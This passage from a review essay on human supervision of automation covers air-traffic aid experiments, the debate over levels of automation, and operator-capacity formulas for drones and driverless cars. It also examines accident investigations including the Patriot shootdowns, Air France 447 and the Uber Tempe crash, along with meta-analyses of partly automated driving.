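More recent laboratory work has tested aids on either side of the proposed boundary. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students at the University of Western Australia controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. They had to accept aircraft into their sector, hand them off as they left, and keep any two from getting too close to each other.

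Half of the students had a lower-degree aid. It highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and left the student to decide whether to act. The other half had a higher-degree aid that found the real conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both aids missed the same six of the 30 conflicts.

Students with the higher-degree aid took 12.1 seconds longer than those with the lower-degree aid to resolve conflicts that the aid missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, and the required separation was 5 nautical miles. But students with the higher-degree aid were not significantly less likely to resolve those conflicts, and they made fewer unnecessary interventions. Their workload was slightly lower, but not significantly.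 The result supports the trade-off for speed but not for accuracy. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or how well the students detected conflicts when the aids were working.

Their other results raise doubts about the usual explanation, that people with too little to do trust the automation and stop paying attention. Students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload had been above their own average, with the odds falling by a factor of 1.75 for each extra point on a ten-point scale. They also handled failures better when their trust was higher than usual. The experiment did not replicate the same group's earlier finding that rising trust slowed people down. The effect of the higher-degree aid on speed may be real even if nobody has explained it properly.

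Students in this experiment encountered a failure about every 15 minutes, so they had good reason to stay alert. In slides for a talk at NASA, Wickens predicted that a high degree of automation would do the most harm at the first failure. Another experiment from the same university, published two months later, came closer to testing this prediction because the automation failed only once. It used a similar task and had 192 participants.

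Some participants had only the highlighting, some had only the aid that resolved conflicts, and some had both. Among those who had both, either the resolving aid failed alone or the two failed together. The table compares each group with participants who had only the resolving aid:

| Aids provided | What failed | Participants who missed the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Resolving aid only | 8 percentage points fewer |
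| Both | Both | 15 percentage points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points more |

When the highlighting kept working, participants also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner. A highlighted pair that nobody had moved made it obvious that the resolving aid had missed something.

The last row contradicts the simple version of the trade-off. The highlighting is the lower degree of automation, so its failure should have been easier to handle, but it was far harder. This is probably because participants used the highlighting to decide where to look and had no reason to examine a pair of aircraft that was not highlighted. Participants with only the resolving aid had no such guide, so they may have kept scanning the whole display.

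In the 204-student experiment, by contrast, failures of the highlighting were no more likely to go unresolved than failures of the resolving aid. Repeated failures may have taught those students to check pairs that were not highlighted. If so, the degree of automation matters less than whether the aid controls where people look and whether they have seen it fail.

The results also bear on a common design choice, which is to leave a simpler aid running underneath a more advanced one. Call q the share of the resolving aid's failures in which the highlighting fails as well. Adding the highlighting changes the miss rate by

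15q − 8(1 − q)

percentage points, which is zero when q is about 0.35. By this rough estimate, the extra aid reduces misses only if the two fail together in less than about a third of cases. Two aids that take their data from the same radar could easily fail together more often than that. The estimate ignores the faster response, and students may not behave like controllers, but it shows why a backup should have its own source of information.

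### Whether levels help designers

The dispute about the trade-off is partly a dispute about levels of automation as a tool for design. If performance depends on the degree of automation in a regular way, a designer can look up roughly what to expect before building anything. Sebok and Wickens (2017), in *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction*, built the trade-off into software tools for designers and checked how well the models predicted operators' performance. ("Black swans" are very rare and unexpected events.)

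David Kaber, who had worked on many of the original experiments, also defended the approach. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepted that predictions based on levels had often been inconsistent, but he considered levels handy and thought researchers should keep them until they had something better. He wanted more finely graded models, backed by more data.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the data would ever become available. They quoted a 1985 assessment that methods for dividing work between people and machines needed large amounts of performance data calibrated to each new design, and that such data did not exist and probably never would. They also thought that complex plants behave in ways that nobody can deduce from experiments on simple tasks. They thought a model that predicted badly should not stay in use just because it had no replacement, since it could lead designers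 to build something unsafe.

In a 1998 simulator study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the sorting from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. They measured how many controllers, protections and automatic programs had been active, for how long, and how often operators had replaced them with manual control. None of their indexes matched the experts' judgement, and they could justify almost any order by choosing the right index.

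Practitioners have had similar trouble with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA working group which found that several airlines' policies had at first defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy. The airlines dropped this after some experience, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger asked whether anyone there found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Kaber, who defended levels, pointed to the car industry, which had adopted a standard set for driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the standard leaves out systems such as automatic emergency braking, although these also take over part of the driving.

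These examples are stronger evidence against using a single scale for a whole aircraft or plant than against asking, for one task, whether a machine should analyse the information or also choose the action. The 2014 team used the idea in the second way. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this defence. They argued that if designers need separate scales for every stage and function, and the right setting changes with the situation, they will end up describing one particular system without making a general prediction.

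Levels of automation also leave out choices that designers have to make. While developing concepts for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to decide whether operators should work with many separate automatic agents or with one that coordinated the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels. A designer who knew only the degree of automation also could not have predicted the results of the air traffic experiments, in which people with the same two aids did better or worse than people with one aid, depending on whether both aids could fail at once.

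## Models and simulations of one person supervising several vehicles

Automation can reduce an operator's work on one machine or let her employer assign her more machines. Military planners hoped that one person could run several drones at a time when each drone needed several people. Companies with driverless taxis also want each supervisor to handle several vehicles, since a taxi that needs a full-time supervisor saves little on drivers. Researchers have therefore tried to calculate how many vehicles one operator can supervise and have tested their answers in simulators.

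### The capacity formula

The calculation needs two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle works acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again. Each vehicle takes up IT seconds of her time in every NT + IT seconds, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, obtain the number of vehicles she can handle by turning that fraction upside down:

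N = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose a drone flies for 60 seconds before it needs new instructions, which take 15 seconds to give. While it flies, the operator can instruct four other drones before the first needs her again, so the formula gives 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones. For a vehicle that she steers by hand, neglect time is close to zero, so N is about 1.

Five such drones would take all of the operator's time, so five is the upper limit. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Each drone in the example takes 20 percent of the operator's time, so a 70 percent limit would allow only three.

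Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen it by slowing a robot down, because the robot then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The operator can handle more robots, but each gets less done. Making a robot more intelligent can also be counterproductive if it runs for longer but needs instructions that take much longer to write.

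Neglect time was difficult to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first put simulated robots at random places, gave them goals and timed how long they made progress on their own. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Neglect time depends partly on the operator, since users redirected robots early when they saw them heading for a dead end, and often gave them short, easy goals because they did not trust them with long ones.

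### Waiting

The formula assumes that the operator starts to help a vehicle the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting (WT):

N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds for attention, the estimate drops from five to 60/30 + 1 = 3.

Some waiting comes from queues, since a person can solve only one complex problem at a time. Queues form even when the operator has time to spare. If the 60 and 15 seconds are averages and the actual times vary randomly (following exponential distributions), an operator with five drones will be idle about 20 percent of the time, yet each drone will wait 19 seconds on average. With three drones, the average wait is 7 seconds. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes a later model that treats the operator as a server working through a queue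 and lets her workload affect how long each task takes.

Switching between vehicles causes further delay. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing a robot, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. The first two hardly arise with a single robot and should take longer as the number of robots grows. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure how long people took to reorient themselves, because mouse clicks do not show when someone has understood a situation.

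The operator may also fail to notice that a vehicle needs attention. This was the largest source of delay when Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones attacking ground targets. Vehicles waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem, 82 seconds while the operator worked on a solution, and 35 seconds in queues. The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the proportions matter more than the seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of the waiting time in easier sessions and 72 percent in harder ones.

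In the harder sessions, including waiting time lowered the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36 percent even at level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. People who used it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. But only three people used each version, and everyone had four drones, so the experiment could not show whether the new estimates were right.

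### Simulations with different numbers of vehicles

The direct way to find an operator's capacity is to add vehicles until performance stops improving. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) describes an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which people redirected missiles in flight, with 13 or 14 participants in each condition. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) used a search-and-rescue task. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), 12 people sent simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. Each mission lasted eight minutes, after which the maze "blew up" with any robots still inside.

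| Task | Vehicles tested | Performance | Workload and awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting missiles | 8, 12, 16 | Significantly worse at 16 | Awareness fell and operators had no time to spare at 16 |
| Search and rescue | 4, 8, 12 | Better at 8 than at 4, worse at 12 | Workload rose with every increase |
| Fetching objects from a maze | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Best at 4 to 6 | People chose the right robot to help less often as teams grew |

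The best number of robots in the maze depends on how many collected objects it takes to make up for a lost robot. People with six or eight robots collected only about three more objects than people with two, though they took more of them from deep inside the maze. They also lost more robots than people with two or four did. Crandall and Cummings added one point for each object and subtracted one for each lost robot. If each lost robot subtracted ten points instead, a smaller team would be better.

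The three limits differ largely because the vehicles needed different amounts of help. A missile flies itself and only occasionally needs a new target. The operator of the maze robots had to find a city on a map each time a robot reached an object, which simulated identifying something on a video feed. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, likewise conclude from earlier studies that people can often supervise fewer vehicles when each needs more manual control. They also report that air traffic controllers can handle about 17 aircraft, close to the figure for missiles. This may well be a coincidence, since the aircraft have pilots.

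### How well the formula predicted capacity

Crandall and Cummings also tested whether the formula could have predicted the result in the maze. They measured neglect and interaction times separately for each team size and calculated N from each set of times. A good formula would give the same N, between four and six, for every team size.

The simple version's estimate of how many robots one person could manage rose almost in step with the number people had during the measurements, and it was in the right range only for teams of six and eight. Interaction time hardly changed with team size, but neglect time grew a great deal. People with two robots had time to keep changing their routes, which ended each period of neglect early. People with eight intervened less and sent them on longer trips. Testing operators with two vehicles each would therefore underestimate how many they could manage.

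With waiting time included, the estimates were fairly consistent but too low, perhaps partly because the formula treats every second that a vehicle waits as a second of the operator's time. That is correct when she has failed to notice a problem, because Cummings and Mitchell counted such waits only while she was doing nothing else. But when a vehicle waits in a queue, she is busy with another vehicle, and that work is already counted as interaction time. In the example with random times, the 19-second wait in the queue lowers the estimate to 2.8 drones, although an operator with five is idle a fifth of the time. Whether five is too many depends on how much harm a 19-second wait does, which the formula does not include.

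Crandall and Cummings got further by simulating the whole team. They modelled how a robot performs with and without attention, which robot the operator chooses next and how long she takes to choose, and ran the model 10,000 times for each prediction. The predictions matched the general trend in objects fetched and robots lost, but were slightly pessimistic. They were least accurate when data from two robots were used to predict results for much larger teams, because people's choices changed with team size.

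### Remote assistants for driverless vehicles

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies with driverless vehicles about the people who assist those vehicles remotely, including how many vehicles each person handles. No company gave a ratio in its reply, and Waymo called its own confidential. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in mid-February the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, which works out to roughly 43 cars per assistant.

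That is far more than the laboratory limits, but some of the fleet is always parked or charging. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week. If they average 15 to 20 miles per hour, including stops, about 1,200 to 1,600 are driving at a typical moment, or 17 to 23 per assistant. This is not far above the 16 missiles that were too many in the simulator, but the jobs are hardly comparable.

Waymo's assistants answer questions from the cars instead of watching them. When a car's software is uncertain about what to do, it sends a question, such as whether a road is closed, and can use or reject the answer. This should remove most of the delay that dominated the drone experiment, since nobody has to notice that a car needs help. But if the software makes a mistake without detecting that it needs help, no assistant is watching who might catch it.

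A driverless vehicle can also usually wait for help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's trucks must remain safe even if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before anyone answers. A taxi that waits too long annoys its passenger and may block a lane, which is less serious than a missile missing its target because of a delay.

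Assistants also share the work. At Waymo, each request goes to any free assistant with the right training, and Tesla's reply describes a similar queue. Pooling shortens waits because one assistant can be free while another is busy. If five operators shared 25 of the drones in the earlier example instead of supervising five each, the average wait would fall from 19 seconds to about 8. This calculation assumes that switching to an unfamiliar drone takes no extra time. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found signs of unused capacity when several operators coordinated.

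Pooling has less effect when many vehicles need help at once. The formula assumes that vehicles run into trouble independently, but a power cut that knocks out a city's traffic lights could leave hundreds of cars needing help within minutes. An average ratio gives little indication of how a company would cope. Zoox says in its reply that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer taxis available.

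The ratio is also a poor measure of how well the cars drive by themselves. Suppose an assistant supervises 20 cars and spends 30 seconds on each request. By the formula, each car must go at least nine and a half minutes between requests, but the same ratio could also be used with cars that request help once a day. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies refused to disclose this.

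A capacity figure also doesn't measure whether the assistants give good answers. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The report does not suggest that the assistant had too many cars to handle. But an assistant who joins for a few seconds has not seen what led up to the question, and giving each assistant fewer cars would not change that.

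## Accident and incident investigations

The operators in accident reports had real responsibilities and often years of experience. They also had no warning of the failure, whereas participants in laboratory studies usually suspect that the experimenter has planned one. But an investigator has only one sequence of events to study and already knows how it ended.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar and a computer to find, classify and shoot down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which nothing fires until a soldier approves, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a soldier stops it. These are roughly levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step, so Patriot crews used automatic mode against them in the 2003 Iraq war. Hawley, an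 Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, had urged caution about this mode in 1992.

The first shootdown, of a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killed both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the jet's descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

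The crew did look for other evidence, so this wasn't simply automation bias. But most of the evidence that could have corrected the computer's error was missing. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification check. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

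The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. They included computer criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and Army training that taught crews to fire early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules.

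After this, Hawley writes, commanders left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. On 2 April the system indicated a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Because standby was what had kept the launchers from firing automatically, the order acted as approval to fire. A launcher fired at once and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

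Accounts differ on what the system had detected. Hawley says that radar interference created a false missile track and that the interceptor's seeker then found the jet. Central Command's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces from a press report, is that a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile. Better classification rules might have prevented the misidentification, but not necessarily the false track.

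According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to one in about 20,000 sorties, but 18 percent of the 11 targets engaged. This is another example of the base-rate problem, because nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

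The board thought the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than this war, and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful, arguing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' situation-awareness skills had atrophied after 12 years of training mainly for ballistic missiles.

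### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In its 2012 final report, the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Because the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot and automatic throttle switched off, as designed. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual stall protection. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

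The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to take over. The ice disturbed the speed readings for about a minute at most. The pilots could still see their altitude and nose angle, and the engines worked normally. The procedure, which they were supposed to know by heart, was to hold a fixed nose angle and thrust. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled within about a minute of the autopilot switching off. It hit the water about three and a half minutes later.

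A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the stall was deepening, because the system treated its readings as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid and the warning started again. The captain had returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, just as the warning was becoming misleading.

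The BEA concluded that the pilot's inputs had destabilised the aircraft and that the crew never recognised the stall. It also noted that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and that no display clearly showed them the speeds disagreed. The crew's takeover closely resembles the kind Bainbridge had warned about. But a single case can't show how much of the crash was due to lack of practice and how much to the confusing displays.

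### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself along set routes, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

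The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting in such cases, to avoid harsh braking for false alarms, so the operator got an audible alert 0.2 seconds before impact. At about 44 miles per hour, the car travelled some 110 metres in the 5.6 seconds between detecting Herzberg and hitting her, but only 4 metres of that came after the alert. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

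The alert came far too late to help, so avoiding the crash depended on the operator watching the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave her failure to monitor as the probable cause, and named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two people to one.

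In January 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, expanded its investigation of BlueCruise, a system in Ford's consumer cars that steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road. Two cars using it had hit stationary vehicles at night in 2024, killing three people. NHTSA reported that BlueCruise had limited ability to detect stationary vehicles at highway speed, partly because it was designed to avoid false detections. Like Uber, Ford had accepted some missed hazards in return for fewer false alarms, and relied on a person to notice what the system missed.

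### Collections of incident reports

Incidents without a crash are far more common than accidents, so researchers can study more of them. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report incidents confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Jones and Endsley analysed 143 of these incidents from January 1986 to May 1992 and sorted the errors in situation awareness by type. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews the results.

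About three quarters of the errors were failures to perceive information, rather than to understand it or predict what would happen next. The most common error, about 35 percent of the total, was failing to monitor available information, usually because of distraction by another task. Gawron gives the example of Eastern Air Lines 401, which crashed near Miami in 1972. Its crew was busy with a faulty landing-gear light and didn't notice that the autopilot was no longer holding altitude. This fits the laboratory finding that people miss failures mainly when they have other tasks to do.

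However, the 35 percent does not measure complacency. Gawron describes these errors as failures to monitor automated systems, but over-reliance on automation was only one of six categories of reasons, and a pilot can neglect an altimeter whether or not an autopilot is in use. Gawron also reproduces Endsley's table of accidents in which situation awareness was a factor. It covers 14 accidents from around the same period and lists an automation failure among the causes of only two.

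The figures also depend on what people report. A pilot cannot report a lapse she never noticed, and she may not know why she stopped watching an instrument. The percentages are shares of errors, not of flights, so they do not measure how often pilots fail to monitor or how dangerous those failures are.

### What counts as an automation failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson use three aviation cases to argue for a wider definition of automation failure. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues also discuss all three cases in *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024).

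Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A system called MCAS was supposed to push the nose down if the aircraft came close to a stall. It activated when a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the airflow) while the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. It then trimmed the aircraft nose-down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as those conditions lasted. In both crashes the sensor reading was wrong. Boeing had expected pilots to respond with an existing checklist, but the faulty sensor also set off many other alarms, which kept the pilots busy.

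On Qantas 72 in 2008, a computer sent some data with the wrong label. The aircraft suddenly pitched down after false readings of its angle to the airflow got past the checks meant to catch them. Turkish Airlines 1951 crashed near Amsterdam in 2009. A faulty altimeter made the automatic throttle reduce power as if the aircraft were about to touch down, while the autopilot kept it on its approach path. The aircraft lost speed and stalled. The captain had close to 11,000 hours on the Boeing 737, and Dekker (2023) found that the airline's training at least matched the industry standard, but criticized that standard for not teaching pilots how the automation worked or what subtle faults could do to it.

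In each case, much of the automation followed its programming but acted on false data. Skraaning and Jamieson called this a systemic failure and distinguished it from two other kinds of automation failure. They listed human and organisational slips separately. The examples below come from their later reply to critics, in which they drew on a collection of accidents by Randall Mumaw:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
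|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | One component or function of the automation fails | Midwest Express 490: iced instruments gave unreliable airspeed |
| Systemic failure | Parts of the system work badly together, or the automation meets conditions it was not designed for | Air Transat 236: an automatic system hid a component failure |
| Interaction breakdown | The design does not fit what operators can see or understand | Asiana 214: the automation was in an unexpected or hidden mode |
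| Human or organisational slip | People misuse or misunderstand the automation | Eastern 401: someone switched off a function by accident |

The categories are hard to apply consistently. Skraaning and Jamieson classify a faulty sensor as a systemic failure, yet they put the iced airspeed instruments of Midwest Express 490 under elementary failures. Air France 447, which also began with ice in the airspeed system, could therefore go in either category. Skraaning and Jamieson also place Turkish Airlines 1951 in two categories. Gawron treats Eastern 401 as a case of distraction, but the table lists it as an accidental deactivation.

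The taxonomy is more useful for showing what experiments leave out. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review by Kanaan and Donmez, who used the taxonomy to classify failures in 93 driving-automation studies. Eighty-two of these studies involved interaction breakdowns, usually an unexpected change of mode, and only two involved systemic failures. Researchers have therefore hardly tested how drivers cope with systemic failures, which may be as important in accidents as the three aviation cases suggest.

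Fifteen commentaries followed the original article. Endsley objected that the taxonomy mixes causes with effects, and that nobody has shown that operators respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson replied to the first objection that they had meant to classify failures, not to model their causes. They conceded the second and said that they were running simulator experiments on it. The second objection matters more to designers, because the categories are of little use to them if operators respond to every kind of failure in the same way.

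*Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment that gives some reason to expect differences, although it did not test these categories. People in a simulated drone control room worked around a failed location display by passing the missing information to one another. When a supposedly autonomous teammate, actually played by a person, made mistakes, participants kept repeating their requests and often gave up. Some assumed they were at fault because they thought the AI should know the task better.

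Endsley also complained that the taxonomy blames operators for slips. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that their list attributes most slips to causes such as poor usability, inadequate training and excessive workload. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argues that the term "automation failure" directs attention to the technology and "human performance challenges" directs it to the operator, so neither term helps to hold organisations responsible. In the Tempe case, for example, the NTSB criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. Chiou suggests using the categories as overlapping labels, so that the people responsible for training, design and management all have to deal with the same accident.

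In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argues that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how well the interface shows the crew what the automation is doing, whether or not the automation has failed. Skraaning and Jamieson find this too limited, because researchers first need to know which failures keep recurring. The interface mattered in all three cases above (Iraq, the Atlantic and Tempe), but a better interface would not have loaded the missing identification codes or made Uber's software recognise a pedestrian.

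### Missing comparisons and hindsight

Endsley also cites accidents involving experienced operators as evidence that the routine–failure trade-off exists outside the laboratory. These accidents show that trained professionals can lose track of what automation is doing, with fatal results. To show that more automation makes this more likely, researchers would also need to know how often crews with more automation, and crews with less, handled similar failures successfully.

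The same gap affects claims about what operators did wrong. Accident files can show how often operators were looking away when accidents happened, but not how often they look away in normal work. Both figures are needed to tell whether accidents are more likely when operators look away. Suppose the operator was looking away in eight out of ten accidents. If operators look away 20 percent of the time in normal work, an accident is 16 times as likely while the operator is looking away as while the operator is watching. If they look away 80 percent of the time, an accident is equally likely in both cases.

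Investigators can sometimes compare an accident with similar incidents. The BEA examined 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. All 13 continued safely, although the BEA found no sign in the records that the crews had carried out the memorised procedure. Omitting the procedure therefore can't by itself explain the loss of Air France 447. The long nose-up input is a better explanation, and without the comparison the two errors might have seemed equally important.

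Figures on equipment failures do not measure how often crews recover from them. RealKM (2017) quotes the finding that the fault on Qantas 72 had occurred only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation. Three events are far too few to estimate how often crews would recover. The Qantas crew recovered and landed safely, though many people on board were injured.

Hindsight can also bias investigations. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff found that people judged an outcome more predictable when they knew it had happened. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to call off the attack after the launch. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, since the evidence stood out only once everyone knew the target was a friendly jet.

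The British finding that the Tornado's track would probably have been reclassified if the crew had waited may well be true, but the crew did not know that when they had to decide, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. Whether they were right to fire depends on how likely a real missile was, given the symbol on the screen. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

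Hindsight could also have influenced Hawley's view that the shootdowns were "incidents waiting to happen". His 1992 warning is better evidence because it came before them, and a member of the Army's investigating team told him that it had predicted everything. However, the published version, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), came out after the shootdowns and discusses them, so outsiders can't easily check how specific the original prediction was.

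Even without hindsight, the operator in the Tempe crash clearly should not have been watching television while supervising a test car. The crash alone can't show whether her behavior was unusual. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but the NTSB found that managers seldom reviewed the recordings, so the company did not know how often other operators looked away without incident.

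## Observation of drivers and users of AI agents

Researchers record ordinary drivers and analyse AI agents' logs to find out what operators do in normal work. Many participants drive on real roads or work on their own software projects, and some have used their automation for weeks or months.

### Partly automated driving on the road and in simulators

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pools 41 studies that compared driving such a car with manual driving. Nineteen took place on real roads and 22 in simulators, with a total of 1,482 participants. The table gives each difference as a number of standard deviations, and a positive number means the measure was higher with automation. By convention,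 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Samples | Difference | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 13 road, 13 simulator | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 6 road, 11 simulator | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side activities, all samples | 7 road, 3 simulator | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side activities, road only | 7 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
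| Side activities, simulator only | 3 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |

Drivers clearly looked away from the road more with automation. Some of their extra glances went to the instrument panel, which may be part of the job because it shows what the automation is doing. But they also looked more at other things off the road (0.40). Neither gaze nor workload differed significantly between road and simulator studies, but Vasta and Biondi had only six road samples for gaze and could easily have missed a difference there.

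Side activities, such as texting or eating, increased greatly in simulators but not significantly on the road, perhaps because people can't get hurt in a simulator. The overall figure of 0.28 therefore depends heavily on three simulator samples. Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some null results went unpublished and that the true figure is lower.

The workload result combines measures that disagree. In the usual behavioural test, the driver responds to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds, and researchers interpret slow responses as a sign of high workload. By this measure, workload was slightly higher with automation (0.13). But a driver may also respond slowly because she has too little to do and her mind has wandered, so this result could instead mean that workload was lower. Bodily signals showed no difference. Drivers rated their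 workload somewhat lower with automation, but the difference was significant only in studies that gave them a side task both with and without automation, where it was 0.58 standard deviations. Automation apparently makes it easier to do something else while driving, and laboratory studies had found complacency when people had other tasks to do.

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), an earlier meta-analysis, found a much larger drop in workload. In 32 studies where drivers rated their own workload, the average on a scale from 0 to 100 was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and distance, and 22.7 in cars that also steered themselves. Another measure came from 12 studies that gave drivers tasks on a display to measure their spare attention. Drivers completed 12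 percent more tasks with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 161 percent more in cars that also steered themselves.

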